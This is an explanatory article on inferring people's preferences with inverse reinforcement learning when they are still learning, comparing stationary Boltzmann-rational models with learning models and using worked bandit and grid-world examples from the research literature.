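# Models of human reinforcement learning for inferring the preferences of people who are still learning

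## Inferring preferences from a person who is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Given a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver took or the songs a listener played, an analyst looks for the reward function that best explains it. A reward function assigns each situation or outcome a value for that person. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for the problem in 2000, intending them for modelling how humans and animals learn and for giving machines goals that are hard to write down by hand. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters.

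People often don't know how to get what they want, but nearly all researchers in this field assume that they do. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of a recommender system whose users cannot know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they try it. Suppose a listener joins a streaming service knowing folk and almost no jazz. She plays three folk records, then tries a jazz record, likes it, and plays two more. If the recommender treats every play as equally good evidence of her taste, it will infer that she likes folk and jazz about equally. A person watching her would guess that she had just found out she likes jazz. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give a similar example of a user who samples a range of film genres before deciding that thrillers are the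 best.

The listener here is the learner, a person who is still finding out which options are rewarding. The recommender is the observer, the system that records her choices and infers her reward function. To do this, the observer needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, which it can then invert. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call this a forward model, since it predicts actions from a person's beliefs and goals. They call the reverse inference an inverse model, which includes the forward model as a component. If the person is still learning, the forward model also has to describe how she learns. Ho and Griffiths report that engineers regularly ask them for an up-to-date, ready-to-use forward model of human behaviour, and that none exists.

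### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in a state s, which includes everything relevant to the decision, such as the time of day and what has just played, and takes an action a. The action brings a reward r, given by the reward function R(s, a), and leads to a new state s′. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy π(a | s) describes how the person chooses by giving the probability of each action in each state.

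People care about later rewards as well as the next one, so the quantity of interest is the return, the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The action value Q(s, a) is the return that a person can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

Many examples in this literature use a still simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and a handful of actions, or "arms", each with its own reward distribution. Only what the person has learned carries over from one choice to the next, and the value of an action is its average reward. Choosing a genre every evening is roughly a bandit problem.

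An outcome is what visibly happens after an action, such as a jazz record playing for forty minutes. The reward is what those forty minutes are worth to the listener. An observer can often record the outcome but has no direct access to the reward.

### The standard assumption

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir recast inverse reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. The observer begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function R, works out how probable the recorded behaviour D would be if R were the true one, and multiplies:

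P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The middle term, the likelihood, is where the forward model comes in. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and Q is the action value that follows from the candidate R. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly differences in value affect the person's choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person gets closer to always taking the action with the highest value. Machine-learning researchers call this function the softmax.

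Economists used the formula first, under the name multinomial logit. Daniel McFadden applied it to single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. Rawat and Rust explain that the person in the economists' model always takes the best action, but the analyst can't see part of each action's value to her. If those unseen parts follow a Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look random to the analyst in exactly the way the formula describes. Ramachandran and Amir instead attribute the randomness to errors in optimising. They also compute Q as if the person will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas Giles and Chan compute it for a person who stays noisy. The two versions coincide in a bandit, because no later step depends on the present one.

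Suppose an observer applies the assumption to the folk and jazz listener, and starts with two candidate reward functions that it considers equally likely. The first gives jazz a reward of 1 and folk a reward of 0, and the second swaps these values. With β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational listener picks her preferred genre with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and the other with probability about 0.12. Three folk plays and three jazz plays then have probability 0.88³ × 0.12³ under either candidate, so the observer still considers the two equally likely. The order of the plays doesn't affect the calculation, so the result would be the same if she had alternated, or started with jazz and given it up.

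The word *stationary* here refers to that indifference to order. A stationary demonstrator follows one policy for as long as the observer watches, so the record is a set of draws from the same distribution. Treating a person as stationary amounts to assuming that they knew the action values before the record began. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, remark that this assumption makes "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, which the assumption rules out. "Inverse optimal control", an older name for a neighbouring problem, would be a better description. Economists make a parallel assumption, rational expectations, under which people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has yet been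 done on inferring the rewards of people who fall short of such standards.

Some of the observer's difficulties have nothing to do with learning. From the softmax formula,

log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

so choices carry information only about differences in value. If every genre were worth ten points more to the listener, she would choose just as before. Doubling all the values and halving β also changes nothing. An observer of a perfectly stationary demonstrator, with unlimited data, would still have to settle such matters by assumption.

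### The simplest model of human learning

Psychologists have been writing down models of trial-and-error learning for over fifty years. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the best-known one to Rescorla and Wagner, who proposed it in 1972 to explain how animals come to expect food after a bell. The person holds an estimate Q of how much reward an action will bring. After taking the action and receiving reward r, the person moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened:

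Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the share of that error by which the estimate moves. This update is called the delta rule. In tasks with several states, the prediction error also includes the value of the next state, which gives temporal-difference learning. Q here is the learner's current estimate of an action's value, which may be badly wrong, whereas in the standard assumption it was the action's true value under some reward function.

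To get from estimates to behaviour, psychologists usually apply the same softmax formula, with the estimates in place of the true values. With two options it reduces to

P(jazz) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Q(jazz) − Q(folk)]))

Suppose that the listener starts with both estimates at 0, that jazz is in fact worth 1 to her, and that α = 0.3 and β = 2. Before she has heard any jazz, she picks it with probability 0.5. When she plays one jazz record, the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, so her estimate rises to 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the probability that she picks jazz next time rises to about 0.65. After a second jazz record, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 and the probability is about 0.73. Although her taste stays the same throughout, the probability approaches 0.88 only after many more records, whereas the stationary model gives 0.88 from the first evening.

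Researchers often apply this pair of equations to human choices, under various names. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* calls the inverse temperature "value sensitivity", while *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* uses the corresponding parameter to represent decision noise. In the model described in *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations*, a low-value choice may be a mistake or exploration, and the formula is the same either way. These two interpretations are quite different for an observer of a novice, since a person who is exploring picks an option partly because she does not yet know what it is worth.

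### Known and unknown payoffs

Psychologists use such a model to solve a different problem from the observer's, so the observer cannot simply borrow their procedure. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two symbols on a screen and sees after each choice how many points it earned. The experimenter set the payoffs and has a record of them. For any candidate values of α and β, the experimenter can therefore replay the session, computing each prediction error, estimate and choice probability, and then look for the α and β that make the participant's actual choices most probable. The experimenter wants to know α and β, or some quantity computed during the replay. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, write that researchers use fitted models to probe the algorithms behind behaviour, find their neural correlates,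 and understand the effects of drugs, illness and interventions.

The observer has the same record as the psychologist, but without the rewards. Chan and colleagues call the simplest version of the observer's task the inverse bandit problem, in which the observer must infer how much reward each arm gives from the sequence of arms a person pulls. The psychologist used the rewards to estimate α and β, but the observer is trying to estimate the rewards themselves, and α and β are useful only if they help with that.

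The learner's estimates depend on the missing column, r. Without it, the observer can't compute prediction errors and can replay the session only by assuming a particular reward function. This can still be very informative. For the six plays above, three of folk followed by three of jazz, the delta-rule model with α = 0.3 and β = 2 makes the sequence about thirteen times more probable if the listener prefers jazz than if she prefers folk, whereas the stationary model makes it equally probable either way. If she preferred folk, she would have learned that from the first three plays, and would then have been unlikely to choose jazz three times in a row.

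The same dependence creates ambiguities that a psychologist does not face. Suppose a listener tries one jazz record and goes straight back to folk. She may have disliked the record, or she may have liked it but learn slowly. With α = 0.05, a reward of 1 raises her estimate from 0 to only 0.05, so she is still almost equally likely to choose either genre next. A psychologist who knew the payoff could tell these explanations apart after enough trials. The observer has to infer both her taste and her learning rate from her choices alone.

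Some studies fall in between. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, participants chose among familiar people to imagine, and the researchers could not know in advance how rewarding that would be. To obtain the rewards, they asked participants for pleasantness ratings, converted these into a two-valued score and used the score as r. Outside such cases, cognitive researchers have mostly taken the reward function for granted, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges. It lists what the reward function is for people and animals as an open question. The psychological literature therefore offers an observer a great deal on how people learn and choose, but much less on the reward function the observer wants to infer.

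### Update rule and choice rule

The delta-rule learner has two parts, and the observer can choose them separately. Giles and Chan describe this structure in general form. A learner has internal parameters w. A choice rule turns w into a policy, and the person acts on that policy. An update rule then takes w and what has just happened and returns new parameters, and the cycle repeats. For the listener, w is her pair of estimates, the softmax is her choice rule, and the delta rule is her update rule.

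The Boltzmann-rational stationary demonstrator can be seen as a learner whose parameters are correct from the start and never change, with the same choice rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that Boltzmann rationality is not in itself a model of learning or exploration. It describes someone who does not always choose the best option. To model a learner, they add the condition that the person's estimates converge to the true values over time, but they do not specify the learning rule.

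A learner also doesn't need to estimate the values of actions at all. Chan and colleagues analyse "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a person facing rewards of 0 or 1 repeats the last action if it earned a 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. Here w is only the last action and its reward.

The division is useful because errors in the two parts affect the inference differently. A mistake about the choice rule distorts how the observer interprets a single decision, while a mistake about the update rule distorts the observer's estimate of what the person knew when she made it. Since each of these estimates builds on the one before, an error in the update rule can carry forward through the record.

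### What changes while the observer watches

A person's behaviour can drift for at least three reasons, and any of them could apply to the listener. She may be learning how much she likes a genre, which changes her knowledge of the rewards. Or she may know that she loves jazz but not how to find it on the service, so her early clicks land on the wrong playlists. In that case she is learning how the environment works, that is, which actions lead to which outcomes. Giles and Chan's example is a person demonstrating a task to a robot, who gets quicker as their grasp of the dynamics improves. Finally, the listener's taste itself may change, and she may be tired of jazz after three months of it.

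People often learn about rewards and about their environment at the same time. A low estimate for an action can then mean that the person expects a poor outcome, or that she predicts the outcome correctly but undervalues it. This ambiguity does not arise in bandit models, which have no environment to learn about. Chan and colleagues study this setting, where the person is ignorant only of the rewards. Giles and Chan also simulate learners who must find out where their actions lead.

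These models do not account for changing tastes. Chan and colleagues mention that preferences shift with experience and time, but in their model, as in the others described here, the reward function stays fixed and only the learner's knowledge changes. In the delta rule, R is constant and Q moves toward it. An observer built on that model cannot represent a listener who really preferred folk in March and prefers jazz in June, so it will attribute her months of listening to folk to ignorance or chance.

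## When it matters to model the learning

A stationary model is simpler to write down and quicker to compute, so an observer should keep it if it loses little accuracy. Chan and colleagues measured that loss in 2019, and Giles and Chan measured it again in 2020. Both studies used only simulated learners. Scoring an inference requires knowing the true reward function, which researchers can set for a simulated learner but can't look up for a person.

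### Mistaking a learner for an expert

Giles and Chan ran their main test on a slippery 5×5 grid in which one square is a hole and two give rewards. Each reward can be any whole number from 0 to 4, so there are 25 candidate reward functions, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 4%. The simulated learner crosses the grid repeatedly. Its action values all start at zero, and it updates them after each crossing by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning. The learner and the stationary demonstrator used for comparison both choose actions by softmax with β = 2.

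When the observer treated the learner as stationary, it gave the true reward function a probability of barely above 4% after 181 crossings, averaged over 150 runs. The opposite mistake, treating the stationary demonstrator as a learner, gave a similarly poor result. An average this low is as compatible with an observer that was usually confident and wrong as with one that stayed undecided, because combining evidence from 181 crossings tends to concentrate the probability on a single candidate.

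Giles and Chan also had the observer judge each crossing by itself. Its inferences were worst for the earliest crossings and improved as the learner's behaviour approached an expert's. The cumulative estimate did not recover in the same way, presumably because it still included the misread early crossings.

Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less damage than assuming no learning. In one set of runs the learner used TD(λ), a family of update rules in which λ sets how the learner judges an action. The range runs from relying on its own estimate of the next state's value (λ = 0) to using the rewards it went on to collect (λ = 1). With a true λ of 0.5, the observer gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20% for any assumed λ between 0 and 0.8. That is five times chance, though 20% still leaves most of the probability on wrong answers. Only the most mismatched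 settings did as badly as assuming no learning.

### When a learner reveals more than an expert

An observer with the right model can sometimes find out more from a learner than from an expert. Giles and Chan measured this by mutual information, the average amount by which the demonstrations reduce the observer's uncertainty about the reward function. On the grid, the learner could be more informative at β = 2, while the stationary demonstrator was more informative at β = 10, where it seldom makes a poor choice. More slipping made the expert less informative, because its actions had less effect on where it ended up. It made the Q-learner more informative, and Giles and Chan suspect this is because the Q-learner converged more slowly and so changed its behaviour more often.

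The same paper includes a case in which watching an expert doesn't help the observer identify the reward function. It uses reward shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties to a reward function in a way that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In a small environment with four states and three actions, the observer had four candidates, which were one reward function and three shaped versions of it. Within any state, the values of all the actions differ between candidates by the same amount, so an expert's softmax choices are the same under all four. The observer therefore gives each candidate a probability of 25% however long it watches. A learner has to build its values from the rewards it receives, and these do differ between candidates. When the observer watched a learner, with β = 5 and 500 trajectories, its probability for the true candidate converged to 1. The environment was designed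 to make the stationary model fail, and the experiment was run only ten times, so it proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are.

Randomly generated environments, with two actions, three to six states and 16 candidate reward functions, are a fairer sample. A single trajectory from the Q-learner was less informative than one from the expert, but the learner's full record was more informative than the expert's in every experiment. In most cases, the learner's record was ahead within the first 30 trajectories. Giles and Chan explain that an expert repeatedly shows what near-optimal behaviour looks like. A learner's changes of behaviour also reveal how rewarding the poor options it tried were.

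### Watching and helping a bandit player

Chan and colleagues used a bandit with four arms. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0, and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. They simulated five kinds of learner:

- An ε-greedy learner picks the arm with the best average so far, except for a random pick one time in ten.
- A win-stay, lose-shift learner repeats an arm only if it has just paid.
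- A Thompson-sampling learner draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the highest.
- An upper-credible-limit learner favours arms that might turn out well, with some softmax noise. Researchers have used it as a model of people playing bandits.
- A Gittins-index learner follows the optimal strategy for a player who discounts later rewards.

The stationary alternative, which they call ε-optimal, knows the payoffs and picks the best arm apart from occasional random choices.

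In the first experiment, the observer only watches. Its score is the log-density it assigns to the true payoffs after five choices. The score starts at 0, so a negative score means that watching left the observer worse informed.

| Actual learner | Observer assumes the correct learner | Observer assumes ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
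| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The correct model scored higher in every row. Chan and colleagues write that the stationary assumption was worse than not watching for the ε-greedy and Thompson sampling learners. Their figures show that this was also true for the upper-credible-limit learner, which had the lowest score of all. The correct model was little use for Thompson sampling or upper credible limit, because five choices from such a noisy learner carry little information under any model. An observer watching an ε-optimal person scored 1.55, so the expert was the most informative person to watch in this task.

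In the full problem, the assistive multi-armed bandit, the observer is an assistant that also acts. Each round, the person asks the assistant for an arm, and the assistant pulls that arm or a different one. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and the resulting reward, which the assistant never sees. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the reward lost over time by not always pulling the best arm.

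If the person already knows how rewarding each arm is and errs only at random, the assistant can pull whichever arm they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays finite however long the game lasts. They also prove that the same rule can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always asks for the arm with the best average so far. Suppose a listener knows that folk is worth 0.5 to her. A jazz record is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, but she doesn't know this. She asks for jazz first, and the record turns out to be worth nothing. Her average for jazz is now 0, so she asks for folk. The assistant plays folk (suppose it settles ties by her latest request). She learns nothing new about jazz, so she keeps asking for folk, which is worth 0.3 less to her per record than jazz on average.

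The listener would have made this mistake on her own, and an assistant that treats her requests as informed choices has no reason to correct it. A different rule provably works. The assistant plays every genre occasionally, less and less often over time, and otherwise plays her most frequent request. As long as she asks most often for the genre with the best average so far, her average regret per evening falls to zero. A similar strategy emerged in a variant where the assistant could either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. Assistants trained to help learners first tried the arms on the person's behalf, then watched her choices, then kept to the best arm. Those trained on the ε-optimal assumption skipped the first stage.

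A person who learns badly can still be easy to help. Win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy because the player leaves even an excellent arm after every loss and so spends a fixed share of the game on worse ones. But the player requests the same arm after a win and a different one after a loss, so the assistant can infer every reward from the requests and play as if it had seen them all. In 50-round games, win-stay, lose-shift players had an average regret of 3.5 with a trained assistant, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone. Across variants of these strategies, the more a learner's first five choices revealed about the best arm, the lower the regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

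### Assuming the wrong kind of learner

Chan and colleagues then paired every assistant with every kind of player, including players it had not trained with. The numbers below are the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance. Someone who always pulled the best arm would earn about 40 on average.

| Actual player | Assumed ε-greedy | Assumed win-stay, lose-shift | Assumed Thompson | Assumed upper credible limit | Assumed Gittins | Assumed ε-optimal |
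|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| ε-optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

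The authors conclude that modelling the learning, even with the wrong learner, generally beats assuming ε-optimality, and this holds in 16 of the 20 pairings of a learner with a wrong learning model. But in 11 of the 20, the player did worse than with no assistant. The authors also write that an assistant trained for the Gittins learner hurts performance "across the board", but it raised the upper-credible-limit player's reward by 0.74. The Gittins player, who was already close to optimal and had little to gain, lost reward under every assumption, including the correct one. An assistant can always avoid this loss by pulling whatever the player asks for, and the authors attribute it to imperfect training.

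A wrong model seems to matter more in these results than a wrong λ did on the grid, but the two tests differ in how wrong the model was. The TD(λ) learners on the grid all shared a softmax choice rule and a starting point, and differed only in the target of their updates. The bandit learners differ in both how they choose and what they remember. An assistant's mistakes also change what the person experiences next, whereas a passive observer's mistakes don't affect the record being observed. The assistant that assumed ε-greedy was the safest of the six, since it helped all four of the weaker learners.

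### Tests since 2020

Later work used more realistic data. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) had simulated decision-makers match patients with donated livers, using the features of real patients and organs from the United States transplant registry. The true reward weights came from a regression on how long patients had survived. Across six kinds of learner, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the stationary assumption estimated these weights with an error of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.14 to 0.25 for a model of a learner with Bayesian beliefs and 0.48 for a guess of equal weights. The improvement over the stationary method was largest when the simulated learner did update its beliefs in the Bayesian way, and was close to zero when it learned and then partly forgot.

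The stationary observer therefore did much better here than on the grid, and recovered about half of what a blind guess misses. This is probably because each decision stands alone and the reward is a weighted sum of visible features, so even a half-informed decision-maker tends to favor roughly the right options. Hüyük and colleagues also applied a looser version of their method to the real allocation decisions from 1995 to 2020. Two blood measures, creatinine and INR, gained weight in the 2000s, after a severity score that relies heavily on both came into use in 2002. Real decision-makers do change, but nobody knows their true reward function, and much of this change probably came from a new guideline rather than trial and error.

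In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) fit a model of learning to human data. Twelve volunteers steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and the researchers trained a neural network on how their steering changed. A robot that used this network to teach ten other people brought their commands significantly closer to optimal than practice alone did (p = 0.001). These participants knew the goal and were learning how the arm moved, so the experiment did not test reward inference. None of these later studies compares an observer that models learning with one that ignores it on people whose true rewards are known.

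Two more general results concern wrong models of any kind. In simulations with fixed biases such as short-sightedness, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational person did far more harm than the biases themselves. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if an adversary picks the error. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a roughly right model of learning is worth having.

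### Deciding how to treat a record

An observer should first check whether the order of the choices matters. A learner tends to try many options early and settle on a few later, and often repeats a new option several times after first trying it. The observer can compare choice frequencies in the first and second halves of the data, or check whether a learning model predicts the choices better in their true order than in a shuffled one. Neither test can prove that a person is an expert, because a slow learner changes too little to notice, and the choices of a listener who gave up on jazz after one bad album look settled.

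A change over time may also have causes other than learning. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers 50 comics from five series and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 9. One group saw the series in rotation and another saw the same comics one series at a time. The order alone changed one series' average rating by 0.57 points within half an hour. Occasional comic readers gave every series higher ratings in rotation, while daily readers preferred one series at a time. People were rating comics they had just read, so their enjoyment itself seems to have changed.

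An observer who suspects that a person's preferences are changing needs a model in which the reward function can change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes a model that switches between several reward functions, and tests it on mice exploring a labyrinth. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also lets preferences change from round to round, but assumes that the person always knows their current preferences.

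Researchers who control the recording can let people practise first. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) gave participants time to get used to a robot's keyboard controls before the experiment began. Giles and Chan found that the earliest crossings mislead a stationary observer most, and they regard this as support for letting people practise. Practice works well when people need to learn a set of controls and ten minutes is enough. It can't help a music service, which records people while they are finding out what they like. Practice also removes information. In the reward-shaped environment, a fully practised demonstrator would reveal nothing about which reward function is true.

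Discarding the early part of an existing record causes similar problems. For the six plays of three folk and then three jazz records, the delta-rule model gave odds of about 13 to 1 that the listener prefers jazz. If the observer drops the folk plays and applies the stationary formula to the rest, the odds become about 400 to 1. The inferred preference is the same, but the odds are far too high if she really is a delta-rule learner. For the listener who heard the dud, dropping the first evening removes the only evidence that she rejected jazz because of one record. Giles and Chan found that demonstrations from some simulated learners were most informative near the beginning, when few past experiences could explain a given choice.

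Splitting the record into intervals and fitting a stationary model to each is no better than using a single stationary fit. When Hüyük and colleagues tried this with five intervals, their estimates of what the decision-maker believed at each point were worse for all seven simulated decision-makers, because each interval had too little data.

Modelling the learning is most worthwhile when the record is short, it starts with the person's first encounter with the options, and the person can't practise beforehand. The grid results are a reason not to do so by default, since treating an expert as a novice was as harmful as the reverse. But the observer there assumed that every learner starts from zero. Hüyük and colleagues estimated the starting beliefs along with the reward, so their model can also describe someone who knew the answer all along. Its error on their stationary decision-maker was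 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the stationary method, although the latter varied widely over only five runs.

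## From a learning rule to a probability for each candidate reward

An observer that models the learning still uses Bayes' rule, and only the likelihood P(D | R) changes. A learner's choice depends on what she has experienced so far, so the order of the choices matters and the likelihood becomes a chain:

P(D | R) = P(a₁ | h₁, R) × P(a₂ | h₂, R) × … × P(a_T | h_T, R)

Here aₜ is her t-th choice, and hₜ is the history of all her earlier choices and their outcomes. The full chain would also include the probability of each outcome, but her taste doesn't affect which outcome follows an action. These probabilities are therefore the same for every candidate reward function and cancel when the observer compares candidates.

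### Replaying the record

Giles and Chan set out the calculation as a short algorithm. The observer creates one simulated copy of the learner for each candidate reward function. All the copies start with the same values, and each candidate starts with its prior probability. The observer then goes through the record one choice at a time:

1. Apply the choice rule to each copy's current values to get the probability of the choice that the person actually made.
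2. Multiply the candidate's running probability by this number.
3. Look up the outcome that followed, and fill in the reward that the candidate assigns to it.
4. Update the copy's values with that reward, and move on to the next choice.

The copies all go through the person's choices and outcomes instead of making their own choices, and they differ only in how much they value those outcomes. The observer has to score each choice before using its outcome, because the person had not seen the outcome when she chose. After the last choice, the observer divides each running probability by their sum to get the posterior.

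The running probabilities shrink with every choice. After about 1,100 choices with a probability of 0.5 each, the product is too small for a computer's standard number format and becomes zero. Wilson and Collins therefore advise adding the logarithms of the probabilities, as Giles and Chan's algorithm does.

Giles and Chan computed the posterior exactly, which restricted them to small sets of candidates. An observer can't list every candidate if a reward can take any value. For their four-armed bandit, Chan and colleagues approximated the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm moves randomly through the possible reward functions and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

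### An example with two buttons

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B. Either button drops an apple or a banana with equal probability, but the learner doesn't know this. She learns by the delta rule with α = 0.5, chooses by softmax with β = 2, and starts with both buttons' values at 0. The observer considers two candidate rewards equally likely. If she likes apples, an apple is worth 1 to her and a banana 0, and if she likes bananas, the values are reversed.

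She presses A and gets a banana, then presses B twice and gets an apple each time. On her fourth press, she chooses B again.

| Press | Q(A), Q(B) if she likes apples | Probability of the press | Q(A), Q(B) if she likes bananas | Probability of the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (banana) | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| B (apple) | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0 | 0.27 |
| B (apple) | 0, 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5, 0 | 0.27 |
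| B | 0, 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.5, 0 | 0.27 |
| Product | | 0.149 | | 0.0097 |

The posterior probability that she likes apples is 94%, or odds of about 15 to 1. If she liked bananas, the first press would have drawn her back to A, but she stayed away from it three times in a row.

A stationary demonstrator who knew the machine would know that the buttons are alike, so she would press each with probability 0.5 whichever fruit she liked. The four presses would then have probability 0.0625 under both candidates, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1 however long the observer watched.

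Giles and Chan analysed a more general version of this machine, in which A gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and B gives a banana with probability 1 − ε. The buttons above are the case ε = 0.5. For a stationary demonstrator who likes apples, A is worth 1 − 2ε more than B. With β = 2, she presses A with probability 0.88 when ε = 0, 0.77 when ε = 0.2 and 0.5 when ε = 0.5. Her choices therefore provide less evidence about her taste as the machine gets noisier, and none when ε = 0.5.

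Giles and Chan found that the information a learner provides doesn't depend on ε. The observer sees which fruit she got and infers her taste from whether she presses the same button again. With the values used here, she repeats her first press with probability 0.73 if she liked the fruit and 0.5 if she didn't, however the machine works. This signal is weak, so over two presses the stationary demonstrator remains more informative than the learner until ε reaches about 0.41.

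The calculation so far takes α and β as known. If they are unknown, the observer needs a copy of the learner for every combination of reward function, α and β, and adds up the results for each reward function. Suppose that, to the observer, α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. With α = 0.05, the same presses give odds of only 1.3 to 1, because a learner that slow would have hardly any preference between the buttons yet. Averaging the likelihoods over both values of α gives odds of about 3.5 to 1, so the observer loses most of its evidence by not knowing how fast she learns.

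### What the observer can see

The observer of the fruit machine, like a music service, sees the outcomes but not how much the learner values them. Each candidate assigns a reward to every outcome, so the observer can use it to fill in the missing rewards and replay the record exactly.

Often the observer sees only the actions. Chan and colleagues study this condition in the inverse bandit problem. A shop may know which restaurant vouchers a customer bought and nothing about the meals. The observer must then average over everything that might have happened:

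P(actions | R) = Σ P(outcomes | actions) × P(actions | outcomes, R)

The sum runs over all possible sequences of outcomes, and both factors are chains like the one above. Suppose the observer knows that the learner pressed A, B, B, B but never saw the fruit. The first three presses could have produced eight different sequences of apples and bananas. Averaging over these gives a likelihood of 0.064 under both candidates, so the odds are 1 to 1 again, because each press is equally likely to please an apple lover and a banana lover. Actions alone can show how rewarding a button is, but not which of its products the learner likes. Researchers who study this condition therefore usually try to infer the average reward of each arm. The problem did not arise in the folk and jazz example because every record of a genre was assumed to be worth the same, so the choice of genre determined the reward.

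The number of possible histories doubles with every choice that has two possible outcomes, and passes a quadrillion after 50 choices. If a person only compares averages, all histories with the same number of wins on each arm leave her in the same state, so the observer can group them to shorten the sum. Otherwise, the observer can simulate many learners for each candidate reward and, at each step, keep mostly those that were likely to make the observed choice.

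Not seeing the rewards also changes what the observer can recover, because the learner's choices depend on the true rewards only through her beliefs about the arms. A softmax learner's log odds of choosing A over B, divided by β, equal the difference between her estimates, so an observer who knew her choice probabilities could calculate that difference. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives a way to do the same for a family of learners similar to Thompson sampling. The probability that one of these learners chooses an arm depends on her estimate for it and on how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty depends only on her initial uncertainty, the noise in the rewards and how often she has tried each arm. An observer who knows the first two can therefore compute the uncertainty without seeing any rewards, and then solve for the gaps between the estimates.

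The inversion becomes unreliable once the learner chooses the same arm almost every time. With β = 2, a choice probability of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 2.3 and a probability of 0.999 to a gap of 3.5. Near a probability of 0.5, the same difference of 0.009 would change the gap by only 0.02. For this reason, Petriconi and colleagues count only the rounds in which the learner picks an arm other than her usual one and both arms still have a reasonable probability. These rounds become rarer as she converges. Their method, which they tested only on simulated data, also needs an estimate of the choice probabilities at each round. This is hard to get from a person who makes each choice once and then learns from it.

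Petriconi and colleagues argue that without further information, a learner's actions can reveal only her beliefs about the rewards. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) assume that the observer also knows the learner's exact algorithm. They show that for some algorithms, the observer's estimates of the average rewards then converge to the true values as the observer sees more choices, at a speed limited by how often the learner tries each arm. These results are compatible. The listener who heard one dud jazz record and went back to folk has shown that she thinks jazz is worthless. An observer who knows how she learns can also work out that this belief may rest on a single record, but can't tell from her choices that she would have loved the next one.

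Knowing a learner's algorithm doesn't help us infer how much better one arm is than another if the algorithm ignores the size of the difference. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner who picks arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to whichever did best. Her choices show which arm won but not by how much, because she would have explored for just as long whatever the margin. A learner who gives up on bad arms sooner than on mediocre ones reveals much more about the size of the differences.

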